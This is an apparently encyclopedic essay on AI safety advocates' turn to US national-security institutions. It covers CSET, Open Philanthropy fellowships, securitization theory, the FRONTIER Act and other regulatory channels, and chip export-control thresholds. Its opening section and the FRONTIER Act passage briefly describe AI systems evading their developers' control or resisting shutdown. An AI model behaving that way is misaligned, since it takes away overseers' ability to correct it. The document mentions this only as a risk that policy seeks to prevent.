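# The case for pursuing AI safety through US national-security institutions

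## How AI safety advocates came to work with US security institutions

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. From about 2019 onward, many of its advocates took their case to US national-security institutions: the offices that license exports of sensitive technology, the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, and the congressional committees that write defense law. The policy-leverage defense is the argument that they were right to do so because these institutions had both the power to act and bipartisan support, a combination few other channels offered. Critics reply that the strategy damaged the advocates' credibility, narrowed the range of harms they worked on, and made other countries less willing to trust American safety efforts.

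### What the advocates feared and what they asked for

Advocates worry about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. They also worry about misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to attack computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Both worries centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because each new generation may have abilities that nobody has yet examined.

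Advocates' proposals became more concrete over the years. In 2019 one of the movement's largest funders mainly wanted better-informed officials and feared that regulation might come too early. Later, many advocates asked for pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. Others focused on compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) needed to train and run AI models. A government that controls access to the chips has some influence over who can build the most powerful systems.

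According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay hostile to US chip policy, the idea of governing AI through compute first became popular among researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The essay traces the idea to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, and indirectly to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It says that in 2021 and 2022 a general concern with misuse turned into a concern with China in particular. In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, Anthropic, an AI developer whose founders gave it a safety mission, asked for better ways to evaluate AI systems for national-security risks and for strict controls on chip exports to countries such as China.

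### The institutions

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most export controls, which are rules that certain goods, software or technology may not go to certain countries or people without a government licence. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency better known for measurement than for security. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, would stand in.

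The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon runs the armed forces and buys a great deal of technology, so it can influence AI companies through its purchasing terms. The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for security and foreign policy. Its staff work in the White House and get the departments to agree on a common policy. The departments then carry out that policy, as the NSC does not issue licences or test models itself.

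In Congress, the armed services committees of the House and Senate draft the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The NDAA is a must-pass bill: Congress is so sure to enact it that members attach other measures to it. The Senate banking committee matters for a less obvious reason, which is that it has authority over export-control law. (In the House that job falls to the Foreign Affairs Committee.)

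### A think tank at Georgetown

Few AI safety advocates had worked in any of these places before 2019. On 28 February of that year, Georgetown University announced the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which would study the two subjects together (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Luke Muehlhauser worked for CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

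Open Philanthropy's grant was $55 million over five years, which was large by its standards at the time. Its reasoning, in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, was roughly that if AI kept advancing quickly, demands for government action would become more frequent. Such action could do a lot of good or harm, depending on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy therefore thought it was worth paying early for a source of good advice.

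Open Philanthropy chose a think tank focused on security because it shared a view that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had put forward in a report called *Technology Roulette*: national-security and foreign-policy officials often care too much about technological superiority. A lead over rivals does not prevent accidents or deal with what Danzig called emergent effects, which belong to a whole system and can't be found by looking at one part of it. Danzig's historical example was the First World War. For AI, Open Philanthropy had in mind arms races, and crises in which each side is tempted to strike first for fear of losing its weapons. It thought the single-minded pursuit of superiority "could make such risks much worse".

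The stated plan was to change how security officials thought, and in particular to make them worry more about accidents. The funder acknowledged that useful advice might be impossible so early, and that drawing attention to AI as a security matter might lead to premature regulation, which it expected could be harmful. It called the grant an "excellent bet" within an approach that accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. These statements come from a public page that CSET's staff reviewed before publication. The page is good evidence of the aims that the funder and the centre were willing to declare, but weak evidence of results, since the centre had barely opened.

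The founding team had strong security credentials. William Hannas had been a senior China specialist at the Central Intelligence Agency, Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber plans in the office of the Secretary of Defense, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the military's court of appeals. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy itself before going to Beijing to study Chinese AI. Besides producing research and briefings, the centre aimed to prepare its staff and students for key roles in the policy community.

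The Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Georgetown University* lists a further $2 million from November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations. Open Philanthropy remained by far the largest funder. After another agreement with Open Philanthropy, CSET said its funding for 2019 to 2025 totaled more than $100 million, and counted over 50 full-time staff and 120 reports.

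### Jason Matheny's career

Open Philanthropy made the 2019 grant largely because it had confidence in CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny. It had consulted leaders in defense and intelligence, and believed that they respected him. It also thought he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", and knew that he shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good.

Matheny's early work had little to do with defense. He holds a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health, spent years in global health, and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that supports research on growing meat from cells. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that accompanied his testimony to a House committee also lists jobs at Oxford University and the World Bank. He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organization of the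 US intelligence agencies, and became its director. According to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, he co-led the national plan for AI research that the White House released in 2016, and he later sat on the White House's Select Committee on AI.

After IARPA, Matheny went to CSET and served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it. In 2021 he joined the Biden White House, where CSET lists him as holding three national-security posts at once: deputy assistant to the president, deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and coordinator at the NSC. In July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), he became president and chief executive of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s.

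His move to the White House put one of the funder's reservations to work. Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that if Matheny left CSET it would have to reconsider its support. It evidently did so and was satisfied, because in August 2021, after he had gone, it recommended another $38.9 million over three years, as Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* shows. (Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants.)

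Others besides Matheny moved from CSET into government. The Cairo Review credits several former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department with driving the Biden administration's export controls, and Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* goes further, treating the controls as close to CSET's own work. Both sources are unsympathetic. The public record clearly shows that CSET people held relevant posts, but it is much harder to establish how much of the policy was theirs.

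### Fellowships

Senior appointments of this kind are rare and depend on who is president. Fellowships could bring in more people at lower ranks. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET and recruited for it in 2019, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy how the idea arose (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot thought this was a waste, but he found few programmes he could send the technical applicants to.

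Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship, which Zwetsloot ran. Fellows go through about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. They then look for a host, which may be a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank, and the host decides whether to take them. Open Philanthropy pays the fellows. In the second round, the standard stipend was $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows, and a placement could last up to two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, fellows in agencies brief officials, write policy documents and help coordinate between departments, while fellows in Congress prepare hearings and draft legislation.

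*Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the launch post on the effective altruism movement's forum, openly stated the aim of growing the community of people who work where US policy meets the funder's "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally. Open Philanthropy would select fellows partly for "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist priorities, and it hoped to produce "translators" who could move between communities. The application page for the next round asked, more loosely, for interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society.

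Fifteen fellows took up places in 2022, at a cost of about $2.9 million according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Open Philanthropy's published list shows that ten went to think tanks, including CSET, and that one of those ten worked on equity in government technology. Two went to the Senate, one to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, where the work included the Senate's AI caucus, and one to a subcommittee on space and science. Three joined executive agencies, but only one of them was an AI fellow, at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The other two, in the Pentagon's policy office and at the health department, were biosecurity specialists.

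The programme then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy and some money from other donors. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and refuses donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain particular policies. This account is noticeably more neutral than the launch post's. Both can be true, since a programme can select people for their interests without instructing them afterwards, but a host office would get a rather different idea of the offer depending on which one it read.

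Horizon was still recruiting in 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invited students and recent graduates to apply for the 2027 cohort. A call for applicants that Rutgers posted the same year lists the Department of War, the White House, the Commerce Department, Senate committees and House offices among past hosts. In August 2026 Horizon held a three-day careers workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) promised participants meetings with senior people in the administration and on Capitol Hill.

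Outside funding for congressional staff is common in Washington, and scientific societies have provided it for decades. TechCongress, a general technology fellowship, placed 15 people in Congress in 2026. Its *Where They're Serving* lists one fellow on the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, working on export controls and semiconductors, and another with the House select committee on China. Others work on privacy, energy and consumer protection. Such lists don't show what any fellow persuaded an office to do.

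### Securitization

When an issue enters the security world, it can undergo what international-relations scholars call securitization. The standard source is *Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes its definition, under which securitization occurs when somebody "uses a rhetoric of existential threat" and thereby takes an issue out of normal politics. That person is the securitizing actor, and the thing that supposedly needs protection is the referent object. The issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", and until then there has only been an attempt, or securitizing move.

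E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* uses France's response to the November 2015 Paris attacks as an example of securitisation. President François Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists that threatened the whole world. He presented the destruction of the Islamic State group as a necessity, and announced border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces domestic powers that would have been hard to justify in ordinary times. The theory concerns how a threat comes to justify exceptional measures, and it applies to real threats as well as inflated ones.

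Some scholars reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics, and it is often unclear whose acceptance counts. Balzacq and colleagues give the example of the British prime minister Tony Blair, who in 2003 failed to win over the public on invading Iraq but won Parliament's vote.

Securitizing AI means treating it as a security threat, which justifies exceptional powers and moves decisions to security bodies. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) looks for this in 25 texts by US government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets. It distinguishes talk of threats, which names an adversary and calls for urgent action, from talk of risks, which describes conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions such as safety margins. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk, although it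 named national security as something to protect. Technical and scientific organisations tended to describe AI as a danger to all of humanity and to call for an internationally coordinated response.

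## The argument from policy leverage and the alternatives it rejects

Set out step by step, the policy-leverage defense has five premises:

1. Advanced AI may cause severe harm, and preventing it takes government action that companies have to obey.
2. Few public bodies could take such action soon.
3. Most of those that could were national-security institutions.
4. These institutions had support in both parties, so their measures could win approval and survive a change of president.
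5. The costs of working with them were bearable.

The conclusion is that AI safety advocates were right to work through national-security institutions.

The complete argument is a reconstruction. Its premises come from different people at different times, who were often arguing about something else. One of them still thought at the end of 2024 that AI did not yet require strict rules.

### Who held the premises

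Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan came close to stating the first and fourth premises together in *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026), a New York Times essay of 4 May. Buchanan had been President Biden's White House adviser on AI. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Ball, he had spent five months in the Trump White House and was the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan. They wrote that AI "poses immediate risks to national security" and that Washington lacked urgency. Their recommendations included tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

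Ball and Buchanan proposed mandatory audits, which would bind companies, so they had accepted the first premise by 2026. They also appealed to both parties on national-security grounds. But they were proposing a programme for 2026, not defending what advocates had done since 2019. Their essay also does little to support the third premise, because a civilian regulator could run the audits.

Ball had earlier been much more doubtful about binding rules. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional after the 2024 election, he called catastrophic risk from AI "a scientific concern, not a cause for imminent strict regulation". He thought the Biden administration had tied AI risk to almost every other progressive cause, citing a NIST risk-management framework that advised companies to consult environmental groups and civil society, among many others, about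 equity and the planet. In his view, this had turned many Republicans against AI safety, and some even wanted to disband the AI Safety Institute. He saw an opportunity for a Republican administration to do better by hiring good technical people to work on major risks alone, but he did not predict that it would.

After that election, one forum post gave advocates more direct strategic advice. It predicted that national-security interests, followed closely by economic ones, would dominate any regulation of AI for the next four years, and it recommended projects that served both safety and those interests. For instance, closer monitoring of the chip supply chain would reduce smuggling to China and help the government oversee AI. The post suggested that the Pentagon might become a key ally, partly because Republicans were less likely to cut its budget than a civilian agency's. It argued that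 treaties devoted purely to AI safety looked hopeless because they would mostly restrict American companies. The post came about as close to the third premise as anyone did, but it was a forecast about one administration, written five years after advocates had begun working with security institutions.

The word "soon" matters most in the second premise. Buchanan told the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk that he and his colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 getting the chip controls into place. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he says he is proud that they took some of the biggest actions "before the whole world woke up". Export-control law already existed, so officials who were convinced that compute mattered could use it without waiting for the public or Congress to agree.

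Security arguments could also succeed in Congress where others failed. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025), a political-economy magazine, describes how Biden's social programme collapsed in Congress while the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories, passed with votes from both parties in August 2022. Rivalry with China made expensive industrial policy acceptable. The Act is an example from manufacturing, but advocates of AI safety could reasonably expect security arguments to work for them too.

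There is good evidence for the fourth premise in the case of chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that work on a package of export-control bills had been "notably bipartisan". *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) likewise describes chip controls as an area of bipartisan consensus, which began in Trump's first term and which Biden greatly expanded. (Tantum Collins worked on technology at the National Security Council. Buchanan disclosed that he advises companies including Anthropic, which has lobbied for such controls.) But the paper adds that the second Trump administration had started to dismantle this consensus after heavy lobbying by industry, which suggests that support from members of both parties does not guarantee support from the president.

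The parties also agreed on matters beyond security. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* compares memos from the Biden and Trump administrations and finds common ground on matters such as transparency about how the government uses AI. The memos differed on equity protections and on notices to individuals affected by AI, which is roughly where Ball would have predicted a split.

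The fifth premise has the fewest defenders in print. Ball's 2024 essay implies one defense. Critics regard a narrow agenda as a drawback, but Ball thought it was the only kind that Republicans would take up. Buchanan and Collins suggest another defense, that rules can contain the dangers of security work. They point to a national security memorandum from October 2024, in which Biden told agencies to use more AI and set limits meant to prevent human-rights abuses and domestic surveillance. Such limits still depend on the next president to carry them out. A year later Trump had not repealed the memorandum, but Buchanan and Collins thought he had made little progress on it and had removed some of the experts needed to implement it.

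### Four tests for any channel

"Could act" and "had support" are loose criteria, and a channel can formally meet both while doing very little. Four questions make the comparison stricter.

For a policy to have leverage, some official or court must be able to make a company do what it would rather not do. A few days before 4 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on federal reviews of new frontier models, but the news site ArcaMax reported that the reviews were voluntary. A company that has doubts about its model, or a rival close behind, has more reason than most to decline a review.

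Policies that can be adopted quickly are often easy to reverse. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI needed no vote in Congress. Its main requirement for developers, to report very large training runs, relied on the Defense Production Act, a security law from 1950. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A statute would have taken far longer to pass, but a new president could not have repealed it without Congress.

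Whether chip controls address the risk depends heavily on which harm the advocate has in mind. They affect who can train powerful models abroad, but not how an American company tests its own. Their effect abroad is also uncertain. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the United States cannot use them to stop frontier AI from spreading. An advocate worried about an authoritarian rival with an overwhelming lead will rate chip controls highly, but one worried that an American laboratory will lose control of its own model should not.

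*Who decides how it is used?* Advocates can help create a power, but officials they did not choose will exercise it. The better a channel does on the first test, the more this test matters. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

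### What else was available

The second and third premises are claims about alternatives, and the alternatives changed a great deal between 2019 and 2026.

| Channel | Position in 2019–2023 | Position in late 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI law | No safety duties on frontier developers | FRONTIER Act introduced in July, in committee in September | Mainly the Commerce Department |
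| State law | No law on frontier safety | Laws signed in California and New York | State officials and courts |
| EU AI Act | Under negotiation | Enforceable against model developers since 2 August | European Commission |
| Liability suits | Little tested for AI models | Suits over deaths of chatbot users | Judges and juries |
| Company commitments | First White House pledges in July 2023 | Published safety frameworks and voluntary federal reviews | The companies |

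**Federal legislation.** Congress passed bipartisan AI laws before 2023, but they dealt with matters such as the government's own use of AI and researchers' access to tools. Serious proposals to bind frontier developers came much later. In April 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the wide-ranging American Leadership in AI Act (PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026)). In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

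The June draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years, meaning that federal law would override them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, although individual Democrats had signed on. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes it as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reports that groups representing industry, labor and civil society all objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

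Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the part about frontier models separately on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, which includes a model giving help, not publicly available, with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

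The duties increase with the size of the company. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.

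"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would face a harder requirement. At least every six months, a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department and independent of the industry, would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. This goes further than an audit, which only checks whether a company has followed its own framework. It also covers unreleased models that a company uses internally. The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the verifier a lot of room for judgement. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

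The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security but could act without that official's agreement. A final order would need written findings of fact, and every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

For anyone mainly worried about American laboratories, the bill would do better than chip controls on compulsion and reach. The difference on the last test is smaller than one might expect, because the same department that licenses chip exports and tests models would hold the power. The procedure would differ more, with rules open to public comment, published summaries of assessments, and a role for state attorneys general who choose to take part.

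The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by the middle of that month (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, called it imperfect and said Congress needed something that could actually pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The bill's six sponsors are split evenly between the parties, which shows that the security route is not the only one that attracts bipartisan interest. But finding sponsors is easier than passing a bill, and defenders of the security route can fairly say that chip controls were in force nearly four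 years before this bill existed.

California moved faster than Congress to regulate frontier AI. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, protects employees who raise concerns, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

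These laws are binding and apply directly to the companies that build frontier models, but Congress could override them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard to replace the patchwork of state rules, so federal success might close off much of the state route. Even so, binding state law arrived about nineteen months after the first serious attempt, which weakens the claim that the security route was the only quick one. That attempt came after ChatGPT had made politicians and voters pay attention, though, and SB 53 probably couldn't have passed in 2021.

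The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators later added most of its rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American companies have to comply if they want European customers.

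The EU is the clearest counterexample to the third premise, because the Commission is a civilian regulator that can impose large fines. Defenders can reasonably reply that American advocates had less influence in Brussels than in Washington, and that nobody could have enforced the EU's rules before 2026. The EU AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Anyone who wants armies and intelligence agencies to use AI more safely has to deal with them directly, so the third premise is close to true by definition for that part of the problem.

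Courts can also compel companies to act, and liability needs no new statute. Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of people who used their chatbots. The prospect of a suit may make developers more careful, but a suit normally follows an injury, the plaintiff has to prove what caused it, and a company could not pay for a disaster that killed thousands. Liability works best for harms common enough that courts have experience with them, whereas advocates of AI safety mostly worry about harms that have never happened.

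Voluntary commitments were the quickest channel. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would test their models before release, with some outside experts involved. A company can drop such a promise when a competitor gets ahead. But promises can also make later legislation easier. Developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required large developers to publish them.

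**A deal with China.** The forum post dismissed treaties, but Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, thought Trump's taste for deals might make an agreement with Beijing possible. They accepted that chip controls had slowed China down, but thought it would eventually have very powerful AI anyway, because it has skilled engineers and Washington cannot keep computing power from it forever. They proposed that the two countries compete and cooperate at once, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they built rival arsenals while signing arms-control treaties and setting up hotlines. Each side would need to check that the other kept its promises, probably by tracking the use of compute.

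They cited Ball's argument that Republicans might focus better on catastrophic risk, but drew nearly the opposite lesson from it to the one in the forum post. Such an agreement would address a danger that no domestic law can, namely two governments taking risks because each fears the other. But it would need the personal backing of both leaders, which advocates had no obvious way to get.

### Then and now

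The second premise is much stronger for 2019 to 2023 than for 2026. In 2022, no civilian channel in the table had binding safety rules in force for frontier models. A funder or official who believed dangerous systems might arrive within a decade had reason to rely on a legal power that already existed.

The chip controls of 2022 restricted the companies that sold chips and the Chinese firms that wanted to buy them. They did not impose safety rules on frontier developers either. The claim that security institutions could act on severe AI risk at that time therefore depends on counting a restriction on a rival's compute as action on the risk. Defenders count it because it may preserve a lead that leaves time for caution. Someone who mainly fears an accident in an American laboratory could conclude that no channel was open in 2022 and that the money was better spent on preparing the ones that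 opened later.

The channels available to advocates also depended partly on where they had placed people. Nobody knows what Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to CSET would have achieved if it had funded work in Sacramento or Brussels instead. The lack of alternatives in 2022 is weaker evidence for the case for working through national-security institutions to the extent that advocates had not tried to build any.

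By 2025 the security route had lost some of its political advantage. Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, described the national-security community that year as "atrophied" and far out of favour with the administration. Technology-friendly officials in the White House and the Commerce Department made the important decisions, and they had resisted stricter controls on exports to China. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht acknowledged that the House select committee on China had revived hopes of a security-led approach to frontier safety. He doubted those hopes because members of Congress can propose bold bills with little political risk when they don't expect to govern with them. He preferred a bargain, building on a proposal by Ball, in which the technology industry's allies would get federal preemption of state laws and safety advocates would get rules for frontier models. The June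 2026 draft was roughly similar to this bargain.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht had made a more basic criticism earlier in 2025, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. It was a response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposed that great powers deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Leicht focused less on the proposal than on an assumption behind it, that security agencies would soon take a leading role in AI whatever anybody did.

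He uses "securitization" more loosely than Buzan and colleagues do. For him, AI becomes more securitized whenever capabilities, or decisions about them, move from civilian and commercial circles to national-security ones. In early 2025 he saw little sign of this. Defense contracts for AI were tiny compared with the defense budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for computing infrastructure, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Private investors were already paying for progress, so the government had no need to, and Trump's allies in the technology industry disliked both regulation and public spending.

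Leicht thought many people predicted securitization anyway because it suited them. It would protect established AI companies from newer competitors and bring defense contractors business. Safety advocates would get the attention of Republicans who did not want to regulate a commercial product. Because these groups were prominent, others started to fit their proposals to the prediction. "Quick, rename the safety institute!" he joked, a few weeks after Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He thought money and draft policies would follow, and securitization would then happen without anyone having asked whether it should.

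He gave several reasons to resist. Officials could dismiss outside experts for not knowing secret facts and keep their own decisions from public scrutiny. Unequal access to AI might provoke conflict between states, and developers in a military race might cut corners on safety. He also thought the change would be irreversible, because people would defend the secrecy, contracts and budgets once they existed.

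The objection has some force against the policy-leverage defense. If advocates helped create the conditions that made security institutions the obvious place to go, citing those conditions is not enough to justify going there.

Much of the best reply to Leicht comes from his own concessions. He accepts that some level of capability would make government intervention nearly unavoidable, and that an outside shock could overcome the barriers he describes. He also says that preparing a message for an expected policy shift is good political strategy. If security agencies will eventually step in, it matters whether they have already heard from people who worry about accidents, which was the reason Open Philanthropy gave in 2019. Events since then have made intervention look more likely. Feith told the Senate committee in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had underscored the risks and opportunities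 of frontier AI in areas like cyber, and an intelligence agency would take an interest in such a model regardless of how people had talked about AI beforehand.

Defenders can add that much of the security work was not securitization in Leicht's sense. He suggests that the governing coalition might see export controls as one of the benefits of the existing commercial system. Civilian officials who decide on chip licences and civilian agencies that test models have not taken over AI development. On this view, advocates could use some security powers without inviting the Pentagon to run the laboratories.

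I find this is where the reply, as a defense of the advocates, becomes expensive.

Defenders who argue that security agencies would have become involved in AI anyway weaken advocates' claim to credit for bringing them in. Their defense then depends more on showing that advocates changed what the agencies did. If advocates did bring the agencies in, they share responsibility for the results, including those Leicht thought nobody could reverse.

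## Export controls on AI chips

The export controls on AI chips are the policy-leverage defense's best example of a security institution that acted. They came early and have cost some very rich companies a lot of money. It is much harder to say whether they have made AI safer, because many other things have to happen before a blocked shipment of chips lowers the chance of catastrophe.

### The legal power

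Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. An older export law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept its rules in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. The 2018 Act gave the president permanent authority to control exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls, and anyone who willfully violates them can face up to 20 years in prison. The Act also exempts BIS from most of the procedures that bind other regulators, so it need not ask for public comment before a rule takes effect, and courts have little power to review its decisions.

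To control an item, BIS adds a technical description of it to the Commerce Control List and gives it a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The entry lists the reasons for control, and a separate chart shows which destinations need a licence for each reason. An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" an application will almost certainly fail, while under "case-by-case review" it has a real chance. An administration can therefore change chip policy a great deal by changing how BIS treats applications, without amending the list.

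The controls depend on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send these chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. This applies even if the chips are going to Malaysia or Ireland. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that BIS had to repeat the point in May 2026. BIS had received questions about whether the requirement still applied after it stopped enforcing a later rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But the requirement did not cover renting, so a Chinese company could still pay to use someone else's chips in another country.

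Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has them made in Taiwan, so many never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule still brings them under American law. It covers a good made abroad if the good is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Every plant that makes advanced chips relies on American machines or software, so the rule covers almost all advanced chips, whoever designed them. In December 2024, BIS applied the same kind of rule to chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It also introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data.

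### The performance threshold

Whether a chip needs a licence for China depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length corrects for that. The rule counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and uses the highest TPP the chip can reach at any bit length. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence.

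Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just high enough for the rule to cover it. The company's later H20 performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and the rule does not cover it.

The rule also has lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise link many small chips together. One of these thresholds begins at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to score just under it. TPP also does not account for memory. The H20 moves data in and out of its memory faster than the far more powerful H100, which makes it useful for running a finished model even though it is poor for training a new one.

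### Four years of rules

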